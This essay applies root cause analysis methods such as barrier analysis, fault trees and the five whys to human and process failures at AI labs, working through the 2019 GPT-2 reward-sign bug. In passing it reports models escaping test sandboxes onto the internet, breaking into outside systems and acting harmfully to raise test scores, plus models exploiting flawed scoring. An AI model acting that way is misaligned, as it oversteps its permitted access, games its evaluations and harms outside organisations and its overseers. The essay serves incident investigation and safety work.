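# Root cause analysis of human and process failures in AI development and deployment

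## What is root cause analysis, and what does it examine at an AI lab?

Root cause analysis is a structured inquiry into why an event happened, carried far enough to find causes that can be corrected to prevent a recurrence. Nuclear operators, airlines, hospitals and chemical plants use it after accidents, and the more careful ones also use it after near misses. An AI lab (a company or institute that trains and tests the most capable AI models) can use it to examine what its own people decided, which procedures they followed or skipped, and which safeguards they were relying on. The model's behaviour is also evidence, but it often results from those earlier decisions, so investigators who stop at "the model misbehaved" have usually stopped too early.

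### The terms, in a school kitchen

Suppose a school kitchen serves pasta to a pupil with a nut allergy. The sauce contains cashews, and the pupil falls ill. The usual sauce had run out, the supplier had sent another brand, and the allergen chart still described the old one. The server checked the chart but did not read the label on the jar, which the kitchen's rules require. The school's adrenaline pen was in a locked office, which delayed treatment by ten minutes.

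All of that together is the event. Nuclear investigators use the word for any unanticipated sequence of occurrences that has consequences for the plant or could have had them, according to *Root Cause Analysis Following an Event at a Nuclear Installation*, a 2015 manual from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). This definition includes near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but did not, through chance or a late recovery. The school would have had a near miss if a teacher had spotted the jar and taken the plate away before the first bite.

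A causal factor is an action, omission or condition without which the event would not have happened or would have been less severe. The substituted sauce, the old chart and the unread jar label are all causal factors. The locked office is also one because it made the illness worse, even though it didn't cause it.

The server's omission was an active failure, meaning an error or violation by someone in direct contact with the system that has an immediate effect. Years earlier, a manager had signed a contract that let the supplier swap brands without telling anyone. That contract term was a latent condition, meaning a weakness created by design, management or policy that goes unnoticed until an event exposes it.

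A barrier is anything meant to stop a hazard from causing harm. The kitchen had a chart, a menu for parents that marked the nut dishes, and a server who checked before serving. But the cook copied the menu from the chart and the server checked against the chart, so all three failed when the chart was out of date. Safety engineers call it a common-cause failure when several barriers fail at once because they share a weakness.

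A root cause is an underlying cause of a causal factor, and one that the organisation can correct. The IAEA's test is to ask whether the event could still happen if the organisation permanently corrected this cause. Retraining the server fails the test, because next month's server will trust the same chart. The school accepts substituted products but has no step for updating the chart, and that gap is closer to the root cause. An investigator could also ask why the supplier ran out of sauce, but the school can do nothing about that.

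The last element is the corrective action, a change made after an investigation to prevent a recurrence. In this example, it might be a rule that nobody opens a substituted product until the cook has updated the chart. The IAEA wants corrective actions to be measurable, such as rewriting a named step in a procedure rather than making sure that staff do the step correctly in future.

The IAEA also expects most events to have a single root cause, though it concedes that philosophies differ. This looks doubtful even in the kitchen example, where the root cause could be the missing step for substitutions or the habit of making every barrier depend on one chart, and the school should probably fix both.

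### Where the methods came from

Root cause analysis draws mostly on three traditions. In the 1970s the US atomic energy programme developed the Management Oversight and Risk Tree (MORT), which treats an accident as an unwanted flow of energy that barriers failed to stop. Analysts use it to trace an accident from the local activity up to the management decisions behind it. Aviation contributed the accident board, a standing body of investigators who look for causes to prevent future crashes and leave blame to the courts. The British psychologist James Reason, in his 1990s books on human error and organisational accidents, gave investigators the distinction between active failures and latent conditions.

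### From data to release

A lab's deployment pipeline is the series of steps a model goes through: training, testing, internal use, release and later updates. Different people make the decisions at each step, and they can make different kinds of mistakes.

It starts with the data and research teams, who choose what text, code and images to collect, what to filter out and how much machine-written (synthetic) material to add. In pretraining the model learns to predict that data, and research leads decide how large the run will be, what goes into the mix and when to stop. A filter that lets the wrong material through is a latent condition, because people may not notice the error until the model is in use. In its August 2026 technical report on its models' break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, OpenAI promised stronger filtering of synthetic data that could introduce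 or reinforce bad behaviour.

The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts automatically scored tasks, called training environments, and training strengthens whatever scored well. The engineers who build an environment decide what earns points, and reviewers decide whether it is fit to use. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes failures at this stage. By spring 2026 the company was producing environments faster than its systems could vet them. Human reviewers dismissed some correct warnings from the automated monitors as false alarms, and flawed environments stayed in training. Misconfigurations also caused a fraction of runs to train on the model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before it acts or answers. Anthropic tries hard to avoid this because it may teach a model to hide its reasoning.

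Labs then test models in sandboxes, computing environments meant to isolate what runs inside them from outside systems. Evaluation teams, sometimes at a contractor, decide which safeguards to switch off, what network access to allow and what to tell the model about its surroundings. On-call staff decide whether an alarm justifies stopping a run. On 27 June 2026, a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged a scan of network ports inside the research environment. Responders traced it to a cybersecurity evaluation, and the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. The break-in at Hugging Face followed two weeks later. The staff's decision may have looked better at the time than it does in hindsight, but it was a human decision at an identifiable step, which is what investigators look for.

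AI labs often start using a model internally before they release it. Staff give it real work, frequently as an agent, a model that carries out tasks using tools such as a browser or a command line. Managers and security teams set its permissions, and the typical failure is that safeguards don't cover some uses. OpenAI had aimed its chain-of-thought monitoring mainly at internal coding and much less at research workloads. Anthropic is building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections than the company intends.

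Senior leaders usually decide whether to release a model. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether the safeguards are adequate and advises the leadership, while a board committee oversees safety and security practice. Investigators look for the same failures as in any approval meeting: weak evidence, a fixed launch date, and tests that don't resemble real use closely enough.

After a model is released, product engineers keep changing the instructions it receives, the amount of reasoning it does and the software around it. These small, frequent changes can alter what users experience even when the model itself hasn't changed.

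### A person's error, a faulty process, a model's behaviour

Anthropic had a clear case of this in spring 2026, when users complained for six weeks that Claude Code, its programming tool, had got worse. The cause was three unrelated changes to the product, with no change to the underlying models. Each change affected a different share of the traffic on its own schedule (InfoQ, *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*, 2026).

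The software developer Simon Willison (2026), in his blog post *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, quotes Anthropic's explanation of one of the three, a change made on 26 March. Engineers wanted the tool to clear old reasoning once, when a user came back to a session that had been idle for over an hour. A bug made it clear the reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session, so Claude seemed forgetful and repetitive.

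To users this looked like the model's behaviour, but the cause was a person's coding mistake, which the company's checks failed to catch. Anthropic reported in its engineering postmortem that the change had passed several human and automated code reviews, several kinds of test and the staff's own use of the product. The bug appeared only in stale sessions and was hard to reproduce, and engineers needed more than a week to confirm the cause. A useful inquiry would go beyond the engineer's mistake and explain why so many checks missed the same corner case.

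Other incidents involve all three, and separating them takes more care. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in the summer of 2026 and found three incidents in which a model got out of a contractor's test environment onto the internet and into the systems of real organisations. The human error was that someone left internet access open. The process fault was that Anthropic relied largely on the environment's configuration as its single layer of defence. The models also took harmful actions on real systems in pursuit of a test score. Closing the connection would not change the models' conduct, and the next misconfigured sandbox would still be open even if the models were retrained.

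Labs' use of the term "root cause" can blur the line between explaining a model's behaviour and describing it. Anthropic wrote of searching its training for the "root cause" of biased reasoning in one of its models, Claude Mythos 5. The term is legitimate if the search ends at something people can change, such as a badly built training environment or a review that failed to catch it. If the search ends at a tendency of the model, the investigators have described the behaviour more precisely but have not explained it.

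The opposite mistake is to name the person closest to the failure as the root cause. According to the IAEA, a single human error directly causes very few significant nuclear events, because designers build the plants to tolerate one. An investigation at an AI lab has to establish whether the lab built its test environments to do the same.

### The postmortem and the high-hazard investigation

After an outage or a serious bug, engineers at software companies write a postmortem, a review of what happened, why, and what they will change. Many companies make postmortems "blameless" so that people will speak openly. AI labs grew out of the software industry and kept the practice. Postmortems superficially resemble nuclear investigations, but the requirements for the two differ considerably.

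One difference is scope. A postmortem usually follows one fault through one service. In the kind of investigation the IAEA describes, investigators also look for other places where the same cause is at work, and search the records of the plant and of other plants for similar earlier events. A full inquiry is reserved for cases where the consequences or the uncertainty about the cause are high enough. OpenAI limited its Hugging Face report to technical lessons and kept its review of how staff respond to alignment incidents as separate, continuing work. The report therefore leaves out the part most relevant to human and process failures.

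Evidence in a postmortem is mostly digital, and software people are good at handling it. Logs and code histories record more than any control room does. In July, for example, OpenAI preserved the storage of a compromised internal server when it took the server offline. But postmortems often lack a fixed procedure for gathering evidence from the people involved. At a nuclear plant, by contrast, the shift manager seals off equipment and documents and keeps those people on site until investigators can speak to them. The IAEA says the best time for an interview is between two and 72 hours after the event, and that witnesses should not confer beforehand.

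Investigations vary in how independent they are. The engineers who run a service commonly write its postmortem because they understand it best. The IAEA asks for a team of at least three, including a qualified investigator and preferably a specialist in human factors. It rules out leaders from the department where the event began. OpenAI brought in the security firm CrowdStrike to validate key findings, and the research groups METR and Redwood Research to assess the models' behaviour. This was real outside scrutiny, but assessing the models' behaviour is different from asking managers why they made their decisions.

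The gap is probably widest in following up on the action items that postmortems produce. After the Claude Code bug, Anthropic decided to give its automated code reviewer more of the surrounding code, because one newer model had caught the bug when it had that context. This action is specific, but the evidence for it is a single bug that the engineers already knew about. Under the IAEA's procedure, each action has an owner, a due date and a criterion for closing it. At least six months after the last action is complete, someone checks whether the actions worked.

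In *Learning From Software Failures*, Anandayuvaraj, Lund and colleagues (2025) interviewed ten engineers at a national space research centre and five at other organisations where failures are costly. They found that engineers learned from failures informally and ad hoc, that failures recurred because there was no structured process, and that lessons were gradually lost to time pressure and staff turnover. The sample is small, and two of the ten were co-authors of the study, so it is weak evidence of how common the problem is, but it does suggest that high stakes alone do not produce discipline. Comparing software with the nuclear industry is also a little unfair to software, because the IAEA based its procedure on some of the best-performing nuclear plants, and the average plant may do worse.

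### Have labs adopted the classical methods?

As of October 2026, no AI lab appears to have named a classical causal-factor method in a published incident report. Anthropic names none in its August account of the changes it made after the July incidents. In the same account, it promises a deeper analysis and plans an independent review with METR. OpenAI organised its technical report into a chronology, lessons and a plan of action, and named no method in the headings or the plan. It did use some of the vocabulary in its public post on the incident, where it wrote of an "evolving understanding of the contributing factors".

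Google comes closest to an exception. Its site reliability engineers, who keep its services running, wrote in an article for the computing association USENIX that they had adopted STAMP, a model by Nancy Leveson of MIT that treats accidents as inadequate control. They also adopted CAST, the accident analysis method built on that model. Google lists a CAST analysis of a Google Maps incident among its public materials and has developed in-house training in STPA, the companion method for finding hazards before anything goes wrong. *STPA Hazard Analysis Practice* (Thomas, Klein and Holthaus, 2026), a set of slides from a March 2026 workshop, shows that two Google staff helped teach STPA there using Google's own on-call procedures as the exercise. So a company that develops frontier AI has people who know these methods well. But the Maps analysis and the workshop exercise concern ordinary software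 services, not how people trained or tested an AI model.

Labs may use such methods privately without publishing about them. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) surveyed the published safety frameworks of eleven developers and found signs that about half had a dedicated framework for incident response and investigation, though they note that internal practice may go further. The published attempts they cite to apply the classical tools to AI incidents come from researchers, who have tried fault trees and human factors methods.

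## How does an investigator get from an event to its causes?

An investigator preserves the evidence, puts the facts in chronological order, and then examines them using several techniques, because each technique misses some causes. A small event at OpenAI in 2019 is simple enough to analyze with all of them.

### The 2019 reward-sign error

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI's researchers trained GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters, to continue passages from books in a cheerful tone. Freelance labellers supplied by Scale AI read an excerpt with four possible continuations and picked the happiest. A second model, the reward model, learned from those choices to score any continuation. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train GPT-2 to write continuations that scored higher.

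A model that trains on the score alone drifts into nonsense that happens to score well (one sample ended "easily easily easily"). To prevent this, Ziegler and colleagues subtracted a penalty, so that GPT-2 trained on

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)]

Here x is the excerpt, y is the continuation and r is the reward model's score. ρ is the probability that the original GPT-2 would write y, and π is the probability that the model in training would. The penalty grows as the new model's writing moves away from the original's, and β sets its strength. The average penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the distance between two distributions, so researchers call it the KL penalty.

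Someone on the team refactored the code (rewrote it without intending to change what it does) and introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward. Training then pushed GPT-2 towards the text labellers rated lowest. Labellers had instructions to reject sexually explicit text even when it was cheerful, so the model soon wrote only sexually explicit text, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep during training and noticed the problem only after it had finished.

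The same bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty, which is why the output was fluent. Neither of OpenAI's accounts includes the faulty code, but the algebra suggests two sign flips. The first, applied to all of R, gives −r + β log(π/ρ), which rewards the model for abandoning natural language and would normally produce gibberish. The second, applied only to the penalty, gives −r − β log(π/ρ), which restores the pull towards natural language but leaves the sign of r flipped.

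This incident comes from an old experiment that was tiny by today's standards, and nobody has reported harm outside the lab. But it involved a person's mistake, a weak process and strange model behaviour, and few later incidents are as easy to analyse.

### Securing the evidence and building the timeline

After an event at a nuclear plant, the IAEA wants someone to take custody of the tools and any replaced parts and to restrict access to the computers involved. It also separates troubleshooting from the investigation. Engineers find and repair the fault and report what they learn to the investigators.

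For a training run, the equivalent evidence is the code before and after the refactor, the run's settings and logs, sample outputs from different stages, the labellers' timestamped choices, and the instructions they had that night. Engineers can easily destroy some of this evidence by fixing the bug and restarting the run in a way that overwrites the old files.

The public evidence about the 2019 event is limited to the paper and OpenAI's post of 19 September 2019, *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences*. The two accounts agree almost word for word, but the same eight people wrote both, so the agreement corroborates very little. Neither account gives the date of the run, its length or the purpose of the refactor.

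Ziegler and colleagues' account of the bug also doesn't quite match their appendix. They write that labellers were told to give explicit text "very low ratings", but the instructions in the appendix are for choosing among continuations and don't mention ratings. They note elsewhere that an earlier version of the task did use ratings from 1 to 10. The bug may date from that version, or "ratings" may just be loose wording. An investigator at the time could have settled this quickly by asking for the instructions.

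Retellings leave out more detail. *The true story of how GPT-2 became maximally lewd*, a post about a popular video on the incident, gives the cause as "flipping a single minus sign". Anyone who started from that version would miss the penalty, so they couldn't explain why the text was readable.

After securing the evidence, the investigator builds a timeline. The IAEA starts it with the facts just before the first failure or inappropriate action, and warns that irrelevant facts, like missing ones, confuse reviewers. The timeline of the 2019 event should therefore start shortly before the refactor, because one that started when the researchers woke up would leave out most of the causes.

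### The events and causal factors chart

An events and causal factors chart is a timeline with the causes drawn in. The investigator usually starts from the significant event and works outwards, placing the main events in a line from left to right, using any set of symbols. Conditions, which are circumstances that affected an event without being events themselves, go beside that event. The IAEA wants investigators to start every root cause investigation with this chart and update it until the end, because the gaps in it show the team what to find out next.

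For the 2019 error, the chart might look like this, with time running downwards:

| Event | Conditions that affected it | Still to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers write the labellers' instructions | Explicit text counts as strongly negative, even when cheerful | Which version the labellers had |
| Someone refactors the code | The change touches the signs of both reward and penalty | Who reviewed the change, and how |
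| The team starts a run on the new code | No check catches the flipped signs | Whether anyone tried a short run first |
| GPT-2 learns to write only explicit text | The penalty keeps the text fluent | When a reader could first have noticed |
| The run continues to the end | The researchers are asleep, and labellers cannot stop it | Whether any labeller complained, and to whom |
| The researchers discover the problem | Training has finished | What they changed afterwards |

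Most of the third column concerns people and procedures. The researchers recorded what the software did but very little about how they themselves worked. This is normal for a technical paper, but an investigation would need more.

### Barriers and changes

In barrier analysis, the investigator names the hazard and the target that needs protection, lists every barrier that could have stood between them, and asks how each one performed. For each barrier that failed or was missing, the investigator asks why and how much its failure or absence contributed to the event. The list should include barriers that worked, since they show what kept the event from being worse.

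In the 2019 case, the hazard was a training signal that rewarded the wrong text, and the targets were the model and, probably, the labellers who had to read its output. The earliest possible barrier was a test of the code before launch, which either missed the bug or did not exist. The researchers' supervision was another barrier, but it stopped when they went to sleep.

The KL penalty is harder to classify. It kept the text coherent, as intended, but this made the outcome worse, because gibberish would have been useless but harmless. An investigator who marks barriers only as "worked" or "failed" would miss this effect.

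Scale also had a quality system for its labellers. It mixed in questions with known answers and dropped workers who did badly on them. This guarded against careless labellers but not against a faulty model, although the labellers may have been the first people to see the fault. In the experiments that gathered labels during training, OpenAI typically received a labelled sample in about 30 minutes. The researchers' proposed remedy suggests that the faulty run was one of these experiments, though this is not certain. They wanted something like Toyota's Andon cord, which any worker on the assembly line can pull to stop production, so that any labeller could halt a bad run. That would help only if labellers were reading the output during the run.

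In change analysis, the investigator compares the event with an occasion when the same task went well, lists every difference, and asks whether each one mattered. If the task has never been done successfully, the investigator can use a similar task or a simulation instead. Often the investigator first does a task analysis, studying on paper how the job should go and then walking through it with the people who did it. Guidance available from NERC, the reliability body for North America's electric grid, lists change analysis as the method for obscure problems.

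In 2019, change analysis would have found the refactor almost at once, because the code was the obvious difference from earlier good runs. But it can't find a weakness that was there all along. If the team had also left its successful runs unsupervised overnight, comparing them with the failed run would not have revealed the lack of supervision. The IAEA therefore warns that change analysis usually identifies direct causes and will not identify root causes. Barrier analysis would identify the missing supervision, but only if someone thought to list supervision as a barrier.

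### Asking why, and when to stop

The five whys is the simplest of the techniques. The investigator asks why the event happened, then why that cause arose, and continues for about five rounds. Applied to the 2019 error, it might run like this:

1. Why did GPT-2 write only explicit text? Training rewarded what the labellers had rejected.
2. Why did training reward it? The code had the sign of the reward the wrong way round.
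3. Why was the sign wrong? A refactor had flipped it.
4. Why did the flipped sign get into a full training run? No check before launch caught it.
5. Why did no check catch it? Perhaps the team had no routine test that a cheerful sentence still scored higher than an offensive one.

The last answer includes "perhaps" because an investigator couldn't settle the fifth question from the public accounts and would have to ask the team. The IAEA recommends verifying each answer on the spot before asking the next question, because a chain built by deduction alone can go wrong at any link. It also suggests reading the finished chain backwards with "therefore" between the steps. Here, that reading would begin "There was no routine test, therefore no check caught the sign, therefore the flipped sign went into a full run" and continue up to the explicit text. If a "therefore" sounds forced, the link is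 probably weak.

The number five is only a convention. The investigator stops at the farthest cause that the organisation can correct. In the 2019 case, there is no use asking why the researchers were asleep, since no lab can correct the human need for sleep. But it is worth asking why a run continued with nobody watching, because a lab can change its schedules, alarms or who is allowed to stop a run.

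At one point the IAEA words the rule more loosely and lets the investigator stop when fixing the cause is "beyond the control or desire of the organization". The word "desire" is a loophole, because managers who don't want to slow down their training runs could declare the inquiry complete just before it reaches their own decisions. It would be better to record the cause and, separately, management's choice not to correct it.

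The rule also keeps the investigator from stopping too soon. The IAEA insists that the root cause of an event at a nuclear plant is never an equipment failure, but the weakness that led to it. The flipped sign is the software equivalent of an equipment failure. Correcting it fixes one program, but the next refactor could introduce a different bug, and the next run could also finish before anyone looks.

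The most likely root cause is that the team could run newly changed training code to the end without testing the direction of the reward or having anyone awake who could stop the run. The IAEA calls such a provisional answer a proximate root cause, meaning the best answer that the available information supports. The team opens a corrective action to amend the report when more evidence arrives.

The investigator then makes two checks to see how far the problem extends. The extent of condition covers everything else the same fault affected, such as other runs on the refactored code. The extent of cause covers other places where the same weakness exists, such as unrelated experiments that nobody watches at night. A lab that checked only the extent of condition would rerun a few experiments and leave the overnight practice unchanged.

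### Fault trees

A fault tree has the bad outcome at the top and, below it, every combination of failures that could produce it. H. Watson and A. Mearns developed the method at Bell Laboratories for the US Air Force, according to *FTA generation using GenAI with an Autonomy sensor Usecase* (2024). Unlike the five whys, a fault tree includes possible causes that did not happen, which the investigator crosses off as evidence rules them out.

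Logic gates connect the levels. An AND gate means that all the failures below it must occur, and an OR gate means that any one of them is enough. If the failures are independent and have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, then

AND: P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

OR: P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

The OR formula works by calculating the chance that nothing fails and subtracting it from 1.

A simplified tree for the 2019 error has "the run finishes with a model that writes only what labellers reject" at the top. Under it is an AND gate with three inputs:

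- the training signal is reversed
- no researcher is watching
- no labeller stops the run

The reversed signal has its own OR gate because either a coding error or a fault that recorded the labellers' choices in reverse could cause it. The recording fault is hypothetical, and an investigator would rule it out by checking the stored labels.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a coding error reverses the signal in 2 runs out of 100 and a recording fault does so in 1 out of 100. The OR gate gives a combined probability of 1 − (0.98 × 0.99) = 0.0298. If nobody is watching 30% of the time and labellers have no way to stop a run, which gives that input a probability of 1, the top event has probability 0.0298 × 0.3 × 1, or about 1 in 112. If labellers are given a cord to stop the run and fail to pull it one time in ten, the probability falls to about 1 in 1,100.

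The tree is useful even without numbers because it yields the minimal cut sets. A cut set is a group of failures that together produce the top event, and it is minimal if taking away any one of them prevents it. This tree has two:

- coding error, no researcher watching, no labeller stops the run
- recording fault, no researcher watching, no labeller stops the run

Better code tests break only the upper set. An effective way for labellers to stop a run breaks both sets, and it would also protect against causes of a reversed signal that nobody has thought of yet. This is a good argument for the Andon cord the researchers suggested.

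Engineers mostly draw fault trees in advance, to work out what can go wrong. *Actual causality in fault trees* (Caltais, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga, 2026) adapts them to explain why something has gone wrong. It applies Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's theory of actual causality, which gives formal conditions for calling one particular event the cause of another, and classifies the theory's different notions of cause by the structure of the tree.

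A fault tree can also mislead. The IAEA recommends it mainly for equipment failures and considers it better at showing how an event occurred than why. In the 2019 tree, "no researcher is watching" is a single box, though explaining it could take a whole inquiry into staffing and habits. University of York researchers point out that a wrong AND gate makes people believe in a backup that doesn't exist, while a wrong OR gate makes a system look weaker than it is.

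### When barriers fail together

Both formulas assume that the failures are independent, which is often wrong. Suppose a lab has two barriers against a bad run, an automatic alarm and a human reviewer, and each fails 1 time in 100 (these numbers are also invented). If they fail independently, both fail 0.01 × 0.01 of the time, or 1 time in 10,000.

But suppose the reviewer works from the same log as the alarm, so that an error in the log defeats both. Reliability engineers describe this with the beta factor, the share of a barrier's failures that come from a cause it has in common with the others. If a tenth of the failures are shared, β = 0.1 (a different β from the one in the reward formula), and the chance that both barriers fail is

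0.1 × 0.01 + (0.9 × 0.01)² = 0.001 + 0.000081 = 0.001081

That is about 1 in 925, nearly eleven times the independent figure, and the shared cause accounts for more than nine-tenths of it. Adding a third barrier that reads the same log would hardly help. If the shared cause disables all three, the chance is 0.001 + 0.009³, still about 1 in 1,000. Halving the shared fraction to 0.05 with only two barriers lowers the chance to about 1 in 1,700. So a lab with several overlapping checks may gain more by making them less alike than by adding another.

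The 2019 error probably involved shared causes of this kind. One bug reversed the reward and also prevented the gibberish that would normally have revealed the mistake. If the team's progress graphs plotted the reward as the faulty code calculated it, the run would have appeared to be succeeding. The researchers were also all asleep at the same time, so none of them could catch the problem, however many might have noticed it by day.

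Common-cause failure is easy to confuse with what the IAEA calls common cause analysis, which means reviewing many minor reports together to see whether the same causal factor recurs. Such a review can reveal a weakness that several barriers share, but it does not involve calculating joint failure.

### Can a language model do the analysis?

Incident reports are accumulating faster than people can investigate them. In *Root Cause Analysis of AI Safety Incidents*, a four-week course project, Mylius (2024) tried using language models to infer possible causes from reports of AI incidents. He hoped to collect causes across many past incidents, and perhaps imagined future ones, so that people could decide which risks to reduce first. He recommended the approach only to users who take the models' shortcomings into account.

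A model that reads a report is limited mainly by the evidence in it. It cannot interview anyone or ask for the logs, so it cannot recover facts the writer left out. Nothing in the popular version of the 2019 error would point to the KL penalty, and the model might confidently supply a plausible cause for the missing supervision. The causes it infers are hypotheses for an investigator to check.

Fault trees also require the investigator to choose the correct logic gates to connect causes. The York researchers tested FLAGPT, an assistant that drafts fault trees, and found it fast but "very far from perfect". An expert working by hand would take three to seven times as long but produce a better tree. They concluded that the assistant works if a safety professional corrects its drafts, so it saves labour for people who already know how to build a fault tree.

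A model can do more with better evidence. In *Breaking the Cycle of Recurring Failures*, Jin, Bei and colleagues (2024) combined language-model agents with the five whys to study incidents in a bank's old software, where divided ownership often led to superficial fixes and repeated failures. They gave the agents records of requested changes as well as descriptions of the problems. Change records would help with an event like the 2019 error because they would point directly to the refactor.

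According to MIT FutureTech's staff profile *Simon Mylius*, Mylius developed and led the AI Incident Tracker, which uses language models to sort incident reports into categories. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) compared eight models with two expert reviewers on ten incidents. On causes, every model agreed with the reviewers' consensus more often than the two reviewers had agreed with each other.

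The causal categories cover the stage of an AI system's life at which the harm arose and whether anyone intended it, but they don't trace the chain of decisions that led to it. Four of the eight models did worse than chance at assigning the risk levels of the EU's AI Act. The best model reached the human level after the team rewrote the instructions, but the team developed and tested the new wording on the same ten incidents.

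### Single tracks and disagreeing investigators

Critics of the five whys object that it follows only one chain of causes, as the 2019 error shows. The chain above began with the explicit text and ended at a missing test. An investigator who began by asking why the run continued all night would have found that the researchers were asleep, then that the labellers had no way to stop the run, and then that the labelling system was built without one. Both chains are correct, but following one would not have uncovered the causes in the other.

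According to the IAEA, the weaknesses of the five whys technique include investigators stopping at symptoms, being unable to find causes they don't already know about, and getting different answers from one another. The IAEA recommends repeating the full sequence of whys several times for the same problem.

The reply to the objection is that nobody should use the five whys alone. The IAEA expects most investigations to need a combination of techniques, chosen as the work proceeds, with the findings organised on an events and causal factors chart. DOE (2024), the US Department of Energy's current standard for causal analysis, likewise sets out barrier analysis, change analysis, the chart and a general model of how events develop, and summarises nine other methods. This is a convincing answer to the problem of following a single track, because a team that had listed the barriers in the 2019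 case would have had to consider supervision, whichever chain of whys it had started with.

The complaint that different investigators find different causes is harder to dismiss. In the tracker study, two reviewers judged the same ten incidents under the same criteria. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was only 0.31 for the severity of harm and 0.56 for the legal risk level. The sample is tiny and neither measure concerns causes, but tracing causes leaves more room for judgement than choosing from a list, so agreement on causes could well be lower. Combining techniques doesn't fully solve this, because the same people draw up the list of barriers and the branches of the tree, and what they don't know will be missing from both.

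Investigators who name different causes may still agree about what happened. If one blames the missing code test and another blames the missing stop mechanism, both may be naming members of the same minimal cut set, in which case fixing either would have prevented the event. They then differ only over what to fix, and can settle that by comparing how many other failures each fix would prevent. If they disagree about facts, such as whether anyone reviewed the refactor, they need more evidence.

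The essay *Hazardous states and accidents* calls root cause analysis "a crap technique for learning from failure". It argues that an accident requires both a system already in a hazardous state and unfavourable conditions around it. In the 2019 case, the hazardous state would be a training run that nobody could stop, and the bug would be the unfavourable condition. This is a fair criticism of any report that identifies the bug and looks no further. It is a weaker criticism of fault trees, which can represent the same idea with an AND gate. Systems theorists have a deeper objection to treating accidents as chains of failures at all.

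## What does "human error" explain?

In both worked examples so far, a person made a mistake. The server did not read the jar, and the programmer flipped a sign. "Human error" describes both correctly but gives nobody anything to fix. *The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System* (Shappell and Wiegmann, 2000) reports estimates that human error plays a part in 70 to 80% of aviation accidents. Shappell and Wiegmann compare blaming aircrew error and stopping there to telling patients that they are "sick". They developed HFACS, the aviation scheme the paper is named after, which sorts causes into four levels, from the act up to the organisation.

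### Kinds of error

Jens Rasmussen distinguished three levels of human performance in *Skills, Rules, and Knowledge; Signals, Signs, and Symbols, and Other Distinctions* (1983). At the skill level, people carry out practised actions, such as typing a familiar command, without thinking about them. At the rule level, they recognise a situation and apply a procedure they know. At the knowledge level, they face a new situation and have to work out a plan.

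James Reason's types of error correspond to these levels. Slips and lapses happen mostly at the skill level. A slip is a failure of attention, in which the person does something they didn't intend, and a lapse is a failure of memory. A mistake happens at the rule or knowledge level, when the person does what they intended but the plan was wrong. A violation is a deliberate breach of a rule.

An engineer who runs evaluations at an AI lab could commit all of these. The examples are invented:

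- **Slip:** She means to stop a test job and stops the training job on the line below it.
- **Lapse:** She opens the sandbox's network connection to install some software, answers a colleague's question, and forgets to close it.
- **Rule-based mistake:** An alarm looks like a fault she has seen many times, so she restarts the job as usual. This time the model has found a way out of the sandbox.
- **Knowledge-based mistake:** A model's score jumps on a new kind of task. She has no procedure for this and concludes that the model has learned the task, when it has found a flaw in the scoring.
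- **Violation:** She approves a colleague's change without reading it, because the deadline is today and the whole team does this.

The type of error matters because the remedies differ. In the 2019 case, the programmer may have mistyped the sign (a slip) or misunderstood which sign the code needed (a mistake), and it is unclear from OpenAI's accounts which happened. Clearer documentation would help only with the misunderstanding, while an automatic test would catch both. Retraining does little to prevent slips, because the person already knows how to do the task.

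Shappell and Wiegmann further divide violations into routine and exceptional ones. A driver who always does 64 mph in a 55 mph zone, because the police ignore it, commits a routine violation, while a driver who does 105 mph once commits an exceptional one. Approving changes without reading them is routine if the whole team does it, whereas copying a model onto a personal laptop would probably be exceptional. An investigator who finds a routine violation has to look for the people in authority who are not enforcing the rule.

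### Conditions that make error likely

Reason (2000) argues in *Human error* that blaming individuals treats the act in isolation from its circumstances. Mishaps tend to recur in patterns, and the same circumstances can provoke similar errors in different people. Gursel, Madadi and colleagues (2024), in *The role of AI in detecting and mitigating human errors*, list poor training, badly designed equipment, badly written procedures, personal stress and noise among these circumstances.

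In 1972 an airliner crashed at night in the Florida Everglades while its crew was trying to fix what turned out to be a burnt-out indicator light. Someone had disconnected the altitude hold by accident, and nobody in the cockpit was watching the altitude. "The crew failed to monitor their instruments" is true, but it leaves out the distraction and the lack of agreement about who was flying the aircraft.

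At an AI lab, an investigator would look for evidence that time pressure, fatigue or an unclear interface contributed to an error. Timestamps can reveal time pressure. If a reviewer approved 2,000 lines of code in four minutes, they can't have read them properly, and the next step is to find out who set the deadline. On-call rotas and the times of overnight alerts give some idea of how tired people were. If someone stopped the wrong job, the investigator can ask several colleagues to use the same interface and see whether they make the same mistake.

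Investigators need to take more care with misleading displays, such as the graphs the researchers may have relied on in 2019, because they have to reconstruct what the screen showed at the time. Shappell and Wiegmann separate a misleading condition from the error that follows it. Pilots approaching a runway at night over dark, featureless terrain feel higher than they are, and some fly into the ground. HFACS classes the pilot's response as the error and the illusion as a condition that led to it.

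Finding one of these conditions does not prove that it contributed, because tired engineers work to deadlines every week without an accident. Change analysis helps if equally tired people did the same job well on other nights.

### Hindsight bias

Hindsight bias is the tendency to overestimate how predictable an event was once you know how it turned out. Suppose a monitor raises 200 alarms in a month and the on-call engineer dismisses all of them after a quick look. 199 are false alarms, and one was triggered by a model probing the network. An investigator who starts from the resulting break-in sees one dismissed alarm, which looks like negligence. But the engineer saw that alarm among many false ones, and the same judgement was right about all the others.

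The investigator can partly correct for this by looking at all 200 alarms. If the real alarm looked like the rest, the problem lies in the monitor or in the number of alarms. If it stood out, perhaps because it was the only one that listed an outside address, the investigator still has to explain why the engineer missed it.

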